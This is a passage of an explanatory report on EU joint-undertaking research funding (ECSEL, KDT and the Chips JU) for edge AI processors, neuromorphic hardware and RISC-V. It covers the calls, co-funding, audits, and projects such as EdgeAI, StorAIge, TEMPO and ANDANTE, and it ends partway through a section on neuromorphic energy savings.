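# EU joint-undertaking research on edge AI chips, neuromorphic hardware and RISC-V (ECSEL, KDT and Chips JU)

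## How the joint undertakings fund chip research

The European Union, participating states and the electronics industry jointly fund semiconductor research through the Chips Joint Undertaking (Chips JU), which has had that name since 2023. Its predecessors were ECSEL (Electronic Components and Systems for European Leadership), which began in 2014, and Key Digital Technologies (KDT), which replaced ECSEL in 2021. The three have funded work on subjects as varied as factory equipment, car radar and pregnancy monitoring. Some of their money has gone to three kinds of hardware for artificial intelligence. Edge AI processors run a trained model in or near the device that collects the data instead of in a data centre. Neuromorphic hardware imitates some feature of the brain. RISC-V processors use an open standard for processor instructions, which anyone may implement without a licence fee.

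### Three names, one partnership

ECSEL replaced two earlier joint undertakings, ENIAC and ARTEMIS. The Council of the EU created it by regulation in May 2014 and capped the Union's contribution at almost €1.2 billion, from the research programme Horizon 2020. In November 2021 the Council adopted the Single Basic Act, a common regulation for joint undertakings under the next research programme, Horizon Europe. This was the legal basis for KDT, which could receive up to €1.8 billion. The Chips Act, the EU's response to the chip shortages of the pandemic, entered into force on 21 September 2023 together with an amendment to the Single Basic Act. According to the Chips JU's *Decades of Innovation*, KDT became the Chips JU as a direct result. The new ceiling was €4.175 billion, part of it from Digital Europe, a separate EU programme. These figures come from the European Commission's *Interim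 Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025). The Commission projects a total of almost €11 billion, including national and private money and the years under KDT.

The Commission, the participating states and industry run the partnership. The associations AENEAS, EPoSS and INSIDE represent industry and write the Strategic Research and Innovation Agenda, a catalogue of research challenges more than 500 pages long. A Governing Board, on which all three parties sit, adopts the rules for evaluating proposals. A Public Authorities Board, made up of the Commission and the participating states, chooses which proposals receive public money, so companies have no vote on that choice, although they have a large say in the content of the calls.

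Since 2023 the Chips JU has run two programmes. Its research calls for electronic components and systems (ECS) continue the work of ECSEL and KDT with Horizon Europe money. The Chips for Europe Initiative, the first pillar of the Chips Act, pays mainly for shared facilities: a platform with chip design tools, competence centres, work on quantum chips and, above all, pilot lines, where companies and institutes can try out a manufacturing process before mass production. The EU has set aside about €1.85 billion for pilot lines, including €700 million for a single line for chips below 2 nanometres. The 2025 research calls had €231 million. The research calls fund the projects on RISC-V car processors and neuromorphic computing, so the largest sums in Chips Act announcements are mostly for other work.

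### From work programme to grant

Each year the JU adds an appendix to its work programme with the topics, budgets and deadlines of that year's research calls. Global topics are open to most of the research agenda, and consortia choose what to propose within it. The open challenges in the Chips JU's *Appendix 5*, which covers 2025, include edge computing with embedded AI, neuromorphic computing, and in-memory computing (calculation inside the memory that stores the data), but a global topic funds an edge AI chip only if a consortium proposes one. KDT introduced focus topics, which prescribe the subject, for areas that the EU and the states thought strategic, such as open-source RISC-V building blocks. These topics took roughly a quarter of KDT's funding.

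Topics also differ in how close to the market the work should be, measured by technology readiness level (TRL). The scale runs from 1, where researchers have observed a basic principle, to 9, where a system has been proven in use. Research and Innovation Actions (RIAs) cover the lower levels and aim for new knowledge and laboratory validation. Innovation Actions (IAs) focus mainly on TRL 5 to 8, through pilot lines, test beds, large-scale trials and sometimes a first deployment. Even a successful IA usually ends somewhat short of a product on sale.

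Applicants submit a project outline and then a full proposal. For the global IA topic of 2025, the JU opened the call on 4 March and accepted outlines until 29 April and full proposals until 17 September. The evaluation criteria were excellence, impact, and the quality and efficiency of the implementation. A consortium could have at most 70 participants and request at most €25 million from the EU, of which no partner could receive more than 30%.

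Participants in these topics need money from their own countries as well as a good mark, and every country has its own eligibility rules. The national rules take up more than a hundred pages of the Chips JU's *Appendix 7* for the 2026 calls.

In December 2025, the Public Authorities Board announced that it had selected 17 proposals from that year's calls. It expected them to receive €659 million of EU and national money: over €314 million for six quantum projects, over €307 million for eight projects from the research calls and over €37 million for three projects on open-source chip design tools. The table lists the figures for each research topic, from DQIndia's *Chips JU advances quantum and semiconductor innovation with an investment over €659mn*, alongside the work programme budgets.

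| 2025 research topic | EU budget | Proposals | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global IA | €70 million | 18 | 3 |
| RISC-V automotive hardware platform (IA focus topic) | €80 million | 1 | 1 |
| AI-assisted vehicle engineering (IA focus topic) | €20 million | 1 | 0 |
| Global RIA | €40 million | 26 | 4 |

In the global topics, about one proposal in six won funding, and another six proposals went on reserve lists. The two focus topics, one of which had the largest budget in the table, drew one proposal each.

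### Who pays

In a co-funded project, the EU, national authorities and the participants each pay part of the cost. One example is TRISTAN, a RISC-V project that KDT selected from its 2021 call and that NXP Semiconductors Germany coordinates. According to the project's public record, reproduced in the University of Bologna's *Speeding up the transition to RISC-V chip architecture*, NXP Germany's share of the work cost €3,587,924. The EU paid €896,981 of this, exactly 25%, leaving €2,690,943 for the German authorities and NXP to cover.

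The record has no figure for how Germany and NXP divided the remainder, but under KDT's general rule, participants could expect a national grant comparable to the EU's. If Germany matched the EU's grant exactly, it paid another €0.9 million and NXP paid about €1.8 million, half the cost. This estimate is consistent with ECSEL, where EU and national grants together covered 48% of costs on average. Large companies get the lowest rate. In the same project, the EU paid 35% of costs for universities, research institutes and small firms. The University of Bologna, for example, received €324,844 towards costs of €928,125.

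The Commission uses a "leverage factor" to measure how much other money accompanies each euro from the EU. It is 3 for NXP Germany (75 divided by 25) and about 1.9 for a partner at the 35% rate. KDT planned for 2.4, with each EU euro matched by one national euro and industry adding €1.40, or 70% of the two euros of public money. ECSEL reached 3.02, and KDT reached 2.53 in its first years. Both figures are based on the spending participants committed to in their budgets rather than actual costs, and neither measures the results of the research.

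The weakness of the arrangement is that a shortfall in one of the three funding sources can block the other two. The 2025 topic on AI-assisted vehicle engineering asked for methods and tools to automate the design of "software-defined" cars, whose functions depend mainly on software. The EU had €20 million available. Only one consortium applied, and the Public Authorities Board turned it down for lack of national funding, which the EU could not simply replace. The rejection does not indicate whether the proposal was good.

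The JU offered the topic again in 2026, with the same €20 million. The Chips JU's *National Budgets* lists five countries that have earmarked money for it: Germany (€5.5 million), Austria (€1.4 million), the Netherlands (€1 million), Sweden (€0.82 million) and Hungary (€0.3 million). This totals about €9 million, less than half of what is needed to match the EU's contribution. Several other countries, including France and Finland, have given only a total for all topics and could still fund this one, but one of Spain's funding agencies has ruled it out. ECSEL had a similar problem. Five of its 25 participating states contributed no money, which limited their own companies' and universities' access to grants.

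### What counts as a result

A chip project can truthfully report success at several stages that are far apart. Engineers may first write an IP block, a reusable piece of chip design such as a processor core or a memory controller. They can test it on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that takes on the logic of the new design. This can show that the logic works, but not how fast the finished chip will run or how much energy it will use. At tape-out, the team sends the finished design to the factory. Working chips come months later, if at all. Projects also report "demonstrators", working examples that show a technology in an application. A demonstrator may be a manufactured chip, an FPGA board or only a simulation.

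CORDIS, the Commission's public database of EU-funded research, has a page for each project with its aims, partners, costs and EU grants. The page is good evidence of who received what and what the consortium promised, but poor evidence of results, because the statement of objectives describes the plan. TRISTAN's partners, for example, wrote there that their ecosystem "will ensure a European sovereign alternative to existing industrial players". Deliverables, the reports and other outputs that a consortium owes under its grant, can document that a design or a test exists, though in them the consortium is describing its own work. A scientific paper with measurements from a manufactured chip is stronger evidence, provided it gives the test conditions. Showing that anyone uses the chip afterwards requires a product, a customer or a later design that contains it.

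The JU also publishes annual reports. According to its table of contents, the 2023 report has annexes with project indicators, patents and the results of technical reviews. These are useful, but the JU is reporting on itself. AENEAS, a member of the JU, welcomed "another year of significant progress" in *Chips JU publishes its 2025 Annual Activity Report* (2026).

### Audits and evaluations

In its 2025 evaluation, which draws on an expert report by the consultancy Technopolis, the Commission praises ECSEL. It credits 96 projects with over 400 patent filings and a "high volume" of scientific publications, on average 2.5 per project. That is more than the evaluators found in comparable EU programmes on 5G or photonics, but it looks modest next to an average EU grant of about €12 million per project. The evaluation is less consistent on KDT. The Commission credits KDT with making Europe a global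 leader in the field, although KDT had started only 30 projects in 2021 and 2022. A few pages away, the Commission concedes that the bottom-up method leaves the mix of projects "essentially to chance". It considered the Chips JU too young to judge and asked it to report project results faster and in more detail.

The European Court of Auditors found in *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) that the joint undertakings' projects generally fitted the EU's strategies, but that nobody had fully measured their effect. The Commission could not tell the auditors how many of ECSEL's projects (91 by the auditors' count) had contributed directly to the 2013 chip strategy. Eight of KDT's 30 projects were designed to serve the strategic objectives, and these received 23% of the funding. The Commission did not monitor how many of the other 22 also served those objectives.

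The auditors examined how the results of three completed ECSEL projects were being used. One project had helped to increase capacity for less advanced chips. The other two had delivered research on cutting-edge manufacturing, but chipmakers outside the EU are now the main users of the resulting equipment. This benefits the firms that sell the equipment, but it is doubtful whether it serves a policy meant to raise Europe's share of production. The sample is small and all three projects concerned manufacturing, so the audit is of little use for judging the uptake of processor designs.

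The auditors asked the Commission for an urgent reality check in 2025 and for work on a new strategy by 2026. Both have since happened in some form, although the Chips Act itself already required an evaluation. In *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), the European Commission summarised that evaluation and largely agreed with its critics that Europe's difficulty is now mainly in industrialising innovation rather than generating it, and that the "lab-to-fab gap" remains a major challenge. It defended the Act as young and expects stable routes to volume production in the coming years. The European Parliament's research service likewise found that the pilot lines' contribution to commercial production was "still emerging" (EPRS, 2026). Both assessments concern the Chips Act as a whole, and mostly its facilities, so the auditors' complaint about missing evidence is still more informative about the research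 calls.

### The law in late 2026

The Commission proposed the Chips Act 2.0 on 3 June 2026. It would repeal the 2023 Act but keep its three pillars. One of these, the Chips for Europe Initiative 2.0, would retain the pilot lines, competence centres, design platform and quantum work and add photonics, the use of light in chips. The new regulation would also do more to create demand for European chips, for instance through public procurement. *Impact assessment / European Chips Act 2.0* reports that the Commission's internal quality reviewers gave the assessment a second opinion of "positive with reservations" and still saw significant shortcomings.

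Parliament and the Council must still agree on the text. The file is with Parliament's industry committee, and EPRS's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), updated on 28 October, still describes it as legislation in progress. The European Committee of the Regions, which only advises, adopted its opinion on 2 December, according to its *Chips Act 2.0*. The 2023 Act applies until a new regulation takes effect.

The review of the Single Basic Act is at an earlier stage. The Chips JU told its members in June that the Commission had opened a call for evidence and given stakeholders until 14 July 2026 to respond. This review may matter more for research on AI chips than the Chips Act 2.0, since the Single Basic Act governs the JU itself and the EU's current budget period ends in 2027. The European Semiconductor Industry Association (ESIA), in its position paper of 5 November, *Multiannual Financial Framework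 2028-2034* (2026), asked that the future JU keep both of its present roles, with protected funding and research calls on subjects that industry proposes.

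## Edge AI processors

Edge AI runs in or near the device that collects the data, such as a doorbell camera that distinguishes people from cats or a sensor that detects signs of wear in a motor from its sound. Training, which adjusts the model using many examples, usually still happens in a data centre. The device only performs inference, which means applying the trained model to new data.

### How it differs from data-centre AI

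A single AI chip in a data centre can draw more than a kilowatt. A car's computer may have tens of watts for AI, and a battery-powered sensor a few milliwatts. Data-centre chips also have tens or hundreds of gigabytes of memory beside the processor, while a microcontroller, the small one-chip computer inside appliances and machines, often has a few megabytes or less. Engineers therefore have to shrink a model to make it fit, for instance by storing its numbers in 8 bits instead of 32.

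Designers often accept these limits to get a faster response. A car at 100 kilometres per hour covers almost three metres in a tenth of a second, so waiting for an answer from a distant server before braking would take too long. The brakes also have to work where there is no signal.

Data centres have one efficiency advantage over edge devices. They can process requests from many users together, reading the model from memory once for all of them. An edge device usually has only one image or sentence to process at a time, so it has to read the model for each one.

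### How an accelerator runs a neural network

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, by weights, which are numbers set during training. It then adds up the products, applies a simple function (often replacing negative results with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. An accelerator is a processor, or part of one, that specialises in these operations.

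Before the device runs a neural network, software called a compiler divides each layer into pieces small enough for the accelerator's own memory. The accelerator then copies the weights and inputs for one piece from the main memory into small, fast memories beside its arithmetic units. It may have hundreds or thousands of these units, usually in a grid. Each multiplies a weight by an input and adds the product to a running total, and neighbouring units share values so that one memory access serves several calculations. The accelerator stores the totals as input for the next layer and repeats the process. After the last layer, an ordinary processor reads the result and acts on it.

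The usual measure of efficiency is TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second per watt. If a network needs 1 billion operations per image and a camera takes 30 images a second, the chip must perform 30 billion operations per second. At 1 TOPS/W, it would draw 30 milliwatts, and a small battery that stores one watt-hour would last about 33 hours. At 10 TOPS/W, it would draw 3 milliwatts, and the battery would last about two weeks.

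This calculation covers only the arithmetic. Fetching a weight from a separate memory chip can easily take a hundred times as much energy as an 8-bit multiplication, because the data has to travel over long wires while the multiplication happens within a tiny circuit. Suppose the camera's network has 10 million weights of one byte each, and fetching a byte takes 100 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a realistic order of magnitude. If the chip fetches every weight once per image, the memory traffic adds another 30 milliwatts, bringing the total to 60. An accelerator with ten times more energy-efficient arithmetic would reduce that total only to 33 milliwatts.

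The camera's network is a fairly easy case because it applies the same weights at many places in the picture. A language model that serves one user must read almost every weight again for each new token (word fragment). With a billion one-byte weights and ten tokens a second, the arithmetic takes 20 milliwatts at 1 TOPS/W, but fetching the weights takes 1 watt, 50 times as much. Much of the research on edge chips is therefore about memory. Designers can keep the weights on the same chip as the accelerator or calculate inside the memory itself, as some neuromorphic designs do.

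### What peak TOPS/W leaves out

Manufacturers usually quote peak energy efficiency, with all arithmetic units busy and the chip at its most efficient voltage. Real networks rarely keep every unit busy, because some layers do not fill the grid of units and others have to wait for data. The figure may also cover only the accelerator and exclude external memory, the ordinary processor and standby power.

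Two peak TOPS/W figures may be based on different kinds of operations. Operations on 4-bit numbers take less energy than operations on 8-bit numbers, but they can make the network less accurate. Some manufacturers also count multiplications by zero that the chip skips. TOPS/W does not measure response time, so a chip with an excellent score can still be too slow for a car.

A more useful figure is the energy per inference for a named network, measured on the whole board at a stated accuracy and response time. For the camera above, this would be 2 millijoules per image, and the arithmetic would use only half of that.

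### EdgeAI: many demonstrators, few chip results

According to its CORDIS entry, EdgeAI was funded through KDT's 2021 call for Research and Innovation Actions, and its coordinator is in Trondheim, Norway. It had 49 partners in 11 countries and a total budget of €35.4 million, according to Innovation News Network's *The EdgeAI project*. The Austrian funding agency FFG dates the project from 1 December 2022 to 31 December 2025 in its record *EdgeAI*, but still listed it as running in August 2026.

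The partners planned 20 demonstrators in industry, energy, food, mobility and "digital society". The money came to less than €1.8 million per demonstrator, and it also had to pay for the research on chips, software and methods that the demonstrators share.

The partners' report on 2024, in CORDIS's *Edge AI Technologies for Optimised Performance Embedded Processing*, gives most prominence to a framework for describing what an edge AI system must do. The partners had also finished the specifications for the demonstrators and contributed to a book, and two doctoral theses had been defended. Their hardware work included two designs for wireless sensor nodes, a concept for mixed digital and analogue arithmetic, and early work on spiking networks. One of the more concrete results is an algorithm, presented by Narges Norouzi and three colleagues at a leading computer vision conference, that merges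 parts of an image during processing. This reduces the amount of calculation in the network and can save energy on many kinds of chip.

EdgeAI's report on the second year of its three-year project contains no measurements from a manufactured chip. Chips may have been made in 2025, and this type of project does not have to deliver a product. But with 49 partners and 20 applications, EdgeAI looks more like a programme for spreading edge AI through European industry than an attempt to build a competitive processor.

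The partners also set up a cluster with related projects, including NEUROKIT2E, which deals with software for embedded AI, and REBECCA, whose partners want to build a complete set of hardware and software around a RISC-V processor. EdgeAI's *Conference Homepage EEAI 2026* (2026) describes REBECCA's system as offering "significantly higher performance" and energy efficiency than existing ones, but gives no measurement to support this.

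### StorAIge: keeping the weights on the chip

StorAIge, an Innovation Action from ECSEL's 2020 call, was closer to manufacturing and dealt directly with the memory problem. The French-Italian chipmaker STMicroelectronics led some 50 partners, according to *StorAIge*, a page by KTH, the university that headed Sweden's share of the work. The trade publication eeNews Europe called it a €100 million project in *€100m project to develop low power edge AI microcontroller*, which would make it almost three times as large as EdgeAI.

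The project combined fully depleted silicon on insulator (FD-SOI) with phase-change memory. FD-SOI places the transistors in a very thin layer of silicon on an insulator, which reduces current leakage. Phase-change memory stores data in a material that switches between a crystalline and a glassy state and keeps its state without power. Flash, the usual permanent memory in microcontrollers, is hard to build into chips with features of 28 nanometres or less, and phase-change memory is one replacement. With enough of it on the chip, a device can store its neural network's weights without external memory and wake from sleep without reloading them.

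According to CORDIS's *High-performance system on a chip for edge computing*, the partners aimed at the start of the project to develop and industrialise this combination at 28 nanometres and to reach 10 TOPS/W. At that efficiency, the arithmetic in the camera example would use 3 milliwatts.

Vinnova's *ECSEL 2020 IA StorAIge* briefly describes the results for the project's Swedish partners, who received about SEK 10.9 million from the innovation agency. The project ran until October 2024, although KTH had expected it to end in June. KTH made SiLago, its framework for chip design, more energy efficient and adapted it to AI. The company Strikersoft developed algorithms for heart failure, atrial fibrillation and sepsis with over 80% accuracy and tested them in SiLago. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without details of the patients and the test, and neither result shows whether the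 chips met their target of 10 TOPS/W.

STMicroelectronics has since returned to the same approach. According to IMA's *Next Generation of edge AI crossing technology fields*, it coordinates NeAIxt, a project from the 2024 call that runs from September 2025 to August 2028 and combines FD-SOI, non-volatile on-chip memory and AI accelerators. The follow-up suggests the company sees a commercial future for the technology, though a chip on sale would be stronger evidence than a new grant. AENEAS lists edge AI and embedded memory among the fields in which projects that ended in 2025 achieved industrial results, but it names no chips.

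### The 2025 call for low-power edge AI chips

In July 2025, the Chips JU opened a call specifically for edge AI chips, with €20 million from Digital Europe. The conditions are in the Chips JU's *Activities launched in 2025 for the Chips for Europe Initiative part*. The Chips JU expected to give each project €4 million to €5 million. If the EU covered 25% to 35% of costs, as in TRISTAN, each project would cost roughly €11 million to €20 million in total.

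The JU wanted prototypes at TRL 6 to 7, tested in real-world conditions and with potential for industrial production. The prototypes were meant to run models in real time, learn on the device and adapt to changes around them without the cloud. Learning on the device is much harder than inference because the chip has to change its weights as well as read them.

Applicants had to overcome the memory bottleneck, and the JU named four groups of technologies for doing so:

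- calculation inside permanent memory, using magnetic, oxide-based or ferroelectric cells
- neuromorphic and analogue designs, including spiking networks
- 3D integration, which stacks memory and processor or places them side by side in one package, so that data travels a shorter distance
- photonic circuits, which use light to calculate or to carry data

The JU also encouraged applicants to use European test facilities and pilot lines. An EU consortium was already preparing one such service. The Finnish research institute VTT announced in *Towards next-generation edge-AI technologies* that, from June 2025, the consortium would gradually open access to process design kits, the files a designer needs to prepare a chip for a particular manufacturing process.

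The JU's call requires prototypes to "achieve ultra-low power consumption", but it sets no numerical target, whether in watts, TOPS/W or energy per inference, and no common test. Two winning projects could therefore both report success with results that can't be compared.

It is unclear who won the call, which closed on 17 September 2025. The 17 proposals that the Public Authorities Board announced that December were for quantum chips, the general research calls and design software, so none came from this call. AENEAS counts 29 funded proposals for 2025, so the other 12 could include edge AI projects, but it does not break the number down. *DIGITAL-JU-CHIPS-2025-IA-LEAI*, Ideal-ist's guide to the call, gives four as the expected number of grants. It also estimates, from the maximum time the rules allow, that applicants should have had an answer by February 2026 and signed their grants by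 May. If the JU kept to that timetable, the projects have started, but there is no public confirmation of this.

### The 2026 calls for data-centre chips

The Chips JU has organised its support for data-centre AI chips differently. In *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, Ceccarelli (2026), who works on microelectronics at the European Commission, told potential applicants in July that the programme exists because nearly all AI chips and complete systems in European data centres come from a handful of suppliers outside the EU. The EU expects to spend about €140 million, seven times the budget of the edge AI call, and national contributions could double that amount.

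The money comes in three stages, and the competitors have to pass a test to move from one to the next.

| Stage | EU money | What companies deliver | Target TRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip demonstrators | €10 million | A circuit board with a working AI chip | 6 |
| Racks | about €60 million (expected) | A full cabinet with cooling, networking and software | 7 |
| Procurement | €70 million | Pilot systems of several racks at the buyers' sites | 8 |

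For the demonstrator stage, each team needs an EU-based company that designed the chip and owns the design. The company must already have sent the chip to a commercial factory and must have samples no later than three months after the deadline. Up to ten teams can receive about €1 million each. They have six months to build the board and get the software running, followed by two months of tests.

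A group of buyers runs the tests. It must include at least one public operator of an "AI Factory" (an EU-backed computing centre for AI) and at least two European cloud companies. The buyers choose the workloads, run all the chips under the same conditions and report on speed, energy use, software and value for money. The Chips JU then awards an "AI Compute Excellence Label" to the best performers, and only they may apply for the rack funding. Ceccarelli gives the example of four consortia with €15 million each. After another round of tests, the buyers purchase pilot systems from the suppliers they prefer. Up to €10 million of the procurement budget is for testing, administration and integration.

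The JU first planned a single €100 million procurement, according to the Chips JU's *Activities launched in 2026 for the Chips for Europe Initiative part*. About ten chip companies would each have received a fixed-price contract of perhaps €2 million for a demonstrator. Under the final rules, the EU pays at most half of a team's costs. This is harder on small companies, but they can go ahead without national money if they cover the rest themselves, so a missing national contribution need not block a project as it did in the 2025 call on vehicle engineering.

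Ceccarelli gave a deadline of 23 September 2026 for both the demonstrators and the buyers' group. The Chips JU's *Open & Upcoming Calls* later listed 1 December for both. The calls closed only days ago, so there are no winners yet. If the JU again takes the maximum time, it will tell applicants the results by about May 2027 and sign grants by August, several months after the planned start in early 2027. The programme should take 42 months, so the last pilot systems might not be running until early 2031.

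### Benchmark or written proposal?

Benchmarks decide which teams move from demonstrators to racks, but they matter less in the rest of the process. Ceccarelli told the applicants that "winners are not picked on paper but by benchmarks", yet teams enter the demonstrator stage with a written proposal of up to 80 pages, which evaluators score for relevance, implementation and impact. The programme's selection criteria also include "relevance for European sovereignty", which no benchmark can measure. The test reports inform later purchasing decisions but do not replace the formal procedure.

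Still, the edge AI call was very different. Applicants could submit up to 260 pages, and selection depended entirely on the proposal. Impact had the highest weight, more than twice that of implementation, so the evaluators' forecast of what a chip might achieve after the project counted more than the team's plan for building it.

Proposal scores also do little to separate good proposals from very good ones. *Lista rankingowa wniosków rekomendowanych do dofinansowania*, a Polish government document on gov.pl, gives the Public Authorities Board's decisions on the general research calls of 2025. In the call for earlier-stage research, 23 of the 26 proposals passed the quality threshold, and four won funding. The ranking depended on the experts' scores and on how well each proposal fitted EU and national policies, so small differences in judgement can decide who gets several million euros.

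A benchmark replaces some of that judgement with measurements that the losers can check. It also limits the cost of mistakes, because the EU will have spent about €1 million on a disappointing chip before the far more expensive rack stage begins. The future customers choose the workloads, so a good result should be relevant to them. This is a considerable improvement, since the EU's auditors could find out little about how earlier results were used.

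However, a benchmark can only compare chips that exist, so a team with a promising new type of memory but no finished processor could not enter. The €1 million pays for a board, software and testing, and comes after the company has found the money to design and manufacture its chip. Companies can also tune their chips and software to the test, and a mature but conventional design may beat a better idea that still has poor software. Written proposals let experts support such an idea before there is anything to measure.

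A single ranking of edge AI chips would also be meaningless because their uses have so little in common. Data-centre operators can agree on a set of workloads, but a hearing aid and a delivery robot need different networks, response times and power limits. The JU could instead have selected the 2025 projects from written proposals and required each to report its whole board's energy per inference on a standard network for its type of application. At TRL 6 to 7, every project should have a prototype to measure.

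## Neuromorphic hardware

The word "neuromorphic" covers two ideas, and a chip can use either without the other. Engineers usually pursue them to save energy. Some chips have artificial neurons that communicate through brief pulses, as real neurons do, so they do little computation while their input stays the same. Others calculate inside the memory that stores the network's weights, much as a synapse both stores the strength of the connection between two neurons and passes signals across it.

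### Spiking networks

The layers of an ordinary neural network pass on numbers such as 0.37. In a spiking neural network (SNN), a neuron either sends a pulse at a given moment or sends nothing, and the information lies in which neurons fire and when. The most common model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has one internal quantity, the membrane potential V, which follows the equation

τ · dV/dt = −V + R · I

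Here, I is the incoming current, R sets how strongly the current affects the neuron, and τ sets how slowly V leaks away. Without input, V falls towards zero. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse and V returns to zero.

Digital chips calculate this in time steps. At each step, the chip multiplies V by a leak factor and adds the weight of every input that has just fired. The table shows this calculation for a neuron with a threshold of 1, a leak factor of 0.8 and two inputs, A (weight 0.5) and B (weight 0.4).

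| Step | Incoming pulse | V after the leak | V after the input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.50 | none |
| 2 | none | 0.40 | 0.40 | none |
| 3 | B | 0.32 | 0.72 | none |
| 4 | A | 0.58 | 1.08 | pulse, V returns to 0 |

If the same three pulses arrived five steps apart, V would never rise above 0.68 and the neuron would stay silent.

Because a pulse is all or nothing, the chip only has to add a weight, whereas an ordinary accelerator first multiplies the weight by an input. The chip can also skip inputs that send no pulse, without reading their weights from memory. This suits sensors whose signals change rarely, such as event cameras, which send data only from pixels whose brightness has changed.

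### Calculation inside the memory

In-memory computing usually uses a grid of memory cells, with each weight stored as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through a cell. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals its conductance times the voltage. The currents from all cells in a column add up along a shared wire, and their total gives the weighted sum of the inputs that a neural network needs.

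| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1: 0.2 volts | 10 µS gives 2 µA | 20 µS gives 4 µA |
| Row 2: 0.1 volts | 30 µS gives 3 µA | 5 µS gives 0.5 µA |
| Total current | 5 µA | 4.5 µA |

The grid in this example multiplies a vector of two voltages by a 2×2 matrix (µS stands for microsiemens, a unit of conductance, and µA for microamperes). It does all four multiplications and both additions at once, and no weight leaves its cell. A 32×32 grid does 1,024 multiplications at once. A converter at the end of each column then turns the current into a digital number.

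The cells should keep their values without power. Besides the phase-change memory used in StorAIge, European projects have worked on four main types:

- STT-MRAM stores a bit in the magnetic direction of a thin layer, which a current can reverse.
- OxRAM has an oxide layer in which a conductive filament forms or breaks.
- FeRAM uses a capacitor with a ferroelectric material, which stays electrically polarised after the voltage is gone.
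- A FeFET is a transistor with a ferroelectric layer, whose polarisation changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on.

### Is an analogue AI chip neuromorphic?

It is hard to say whether an analogue in-memory chip that runs an ordinary neural network is neuromorphic. It stores data and computes in the same place, but it does not send pulses, and its results match those of a conventional accelerator except for analogue errors.

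Researchers disagree about what counts as neuromorphic. Fraunhofer EMFT's *Analog Accelerator for Inference at the Edge* describes an analog inference chip as a contribution to "neuromorphic computing capabilities". The review *Ferroelectric Hafnium Oxide for In-Memory Computing* treats ordinary inference and event-driven neuromorphic processing as separate uses of the same memory. The partners in TEMPO, an ECSEL project, used the broadest definition of the three. In their plan on CORDIS, they count "highly optimized" engines for ordinary deep networks as neuromorphic, whether or not the engines calculate in memory.

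The in-memory chip can reasonably be called neuromorphic, as long as the label isn't taken to mean that it has the benefits of spike-based computing. TEMPO's definition of the term is too broad to be useful, because almost any edge AI accelerator would meet it.

### TEMPO: new memories on factory wafers

TEMPO came from ECSEL's 2018 call for Research and Innovation Actions and cost about €33 million. The industry association ARTEMIS-IA puts the EU's contribution at €10.45 million on its page *TEMPO*. The Belgian research institute imec led 19 members, including STMicroelectronics, Bosch and Valeo, according to its *How to get a server rack in your back pocket?*

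The partners built three of the four memory types: STT-MRAM, OxRAM on wafers from STMicroelectronics, and FeRAM on GlobalFoundries' 28-nanometre process. CORDIS's *Technology and hardware for neuromorphic computing*, the project's final report, also mentions finished chips for both spiking and ordinary networks.

To make the memories, a commercial factory produced wafers with ordinary transistors, and a research institute added the memory on top. Moving wafers between cleanrooms is difficult because traces of metal from one can ruin chips in another. The partners agreed on acceptance criteria for the wafers, studied contamination (especially by lithium) and completed trial exchanges. These procedures may be TEMPO's most useful result, since later projects can use them whichever memory turns out best.

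The partners also developed 11 demonstrators in health, electronics, industry and mobility. They reported meeting all their objectives and comparing the technologies in a "holistic" benchmark, but the public summary has no energy or accuracy figures. CORDIS's *Neural pathways inspire computing breakthroughs* credits TEMPO with more than 100 scientific articles, but the final report's count of more than 100 includes abstracts and press releases. Björn Debaillie of imec, who coordinated the project, said that market adoption was "evolving gradually".

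In *Optimizing the energy consumption of spiking neural networks for neuromorphic applications* (2019), one of the papers TEMPO helped to fund, employees of the company aiCTX trained spiking networks to use fewer operations at similar accuracy. Their method is software, so it could help on many chips, but they did not test TEMPO's memories.

### ANDANTE: a change of factory

ANDANTE, from ECSEL's 2019 call, continued some of this work with 30 partners and €11.85 million from the EU, according to ARTEMIS-IA's *ANDANTE*. The partners wanted to build accelerators for ordinary and spiking neural networks and try them in cars, farming, industry and consumer devices.

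Partway through the project, the partners moved some of their designs from STMicroelectronics' 28-nanometre FD-SOI process to GlobalFoundries' 22-nanometre version. Each factory has its own design rules and library of basic circuits, so the engineers could not reuse the same files unchanged. The move caused a six-month delay that affected both the chips and the applications, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. The partners also redefined one of the spiking chips for another STMicroelectronics process, which includes phase-change memory. In May 2022, two years into a project planned for three, the chips were still being designed.

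ANDANTE almost certainly ended on 29 February 2024, the date given in *ANDANTE* (2021), a record kept by the German research centre GSI. The project began in June 2020, and CORDIS's *Ai for New Devices And Technologies at the Edge* lists newsletters up to month 45, which was February 2024. ARTEMIS-IA and Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Ai for New Devices And Technologies at the Edge* give May 2023, which was the originally planned end date.

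The deliverables on that CORDIS page are four sets of newsletters, a description of the website and an analysis of requirements, so the evidence on ANDANTE's hardware must come from its papers. The dozens of papers cover subjects from magnetic memory to insects on tomato plants. Several report experiments with FeFET arrays, and others concern two digital neuromorphic processors, SpiNNaker2 and imec's SENECA.

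Tang, Safa and colleagues (2023) published the energy use of each SENECA instruction in *Open the box of digital neuromorphic processor*. They ran every instruction 8,000 times with random data in a simulation of the 22-nanometre design, using a tool whose power estimates are within 15% of those from the final check before manufacture. They left out the control processor and the on-chip network, which they expected to use little energy by comparison. The figures help programmers choose between algorithms, but they are estimates, not measurements from a working chip.

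### Do neuromorphic designs save energy?

The case for neuromorphic hardware is that most neurons are silent most of the time, analogue memory can calculate without moving weights, and engineers can train networks to run on such chips without losing much accuracy. These arguments have some merit, but the savings are smaller than expected from the theory.

On SpiNNaker2, memory reads limit the energy saved by sparse activity. According to design estimates quoted in *Energy-efficient End-to-End Communication System with Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), a multiplication followed by an addition takes 293 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule), and a read from a small local memory takes 296. The paper assumes that an addition alone uses a fifth of the energy of the combined operation, or about 59 femtojoules. Spikes need only the addition, so they save 80% of the arithmetic energy. When each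 operation also requires one memory read, the total is 355 femtojoules with spikes and 589 without, a saving of 40%.

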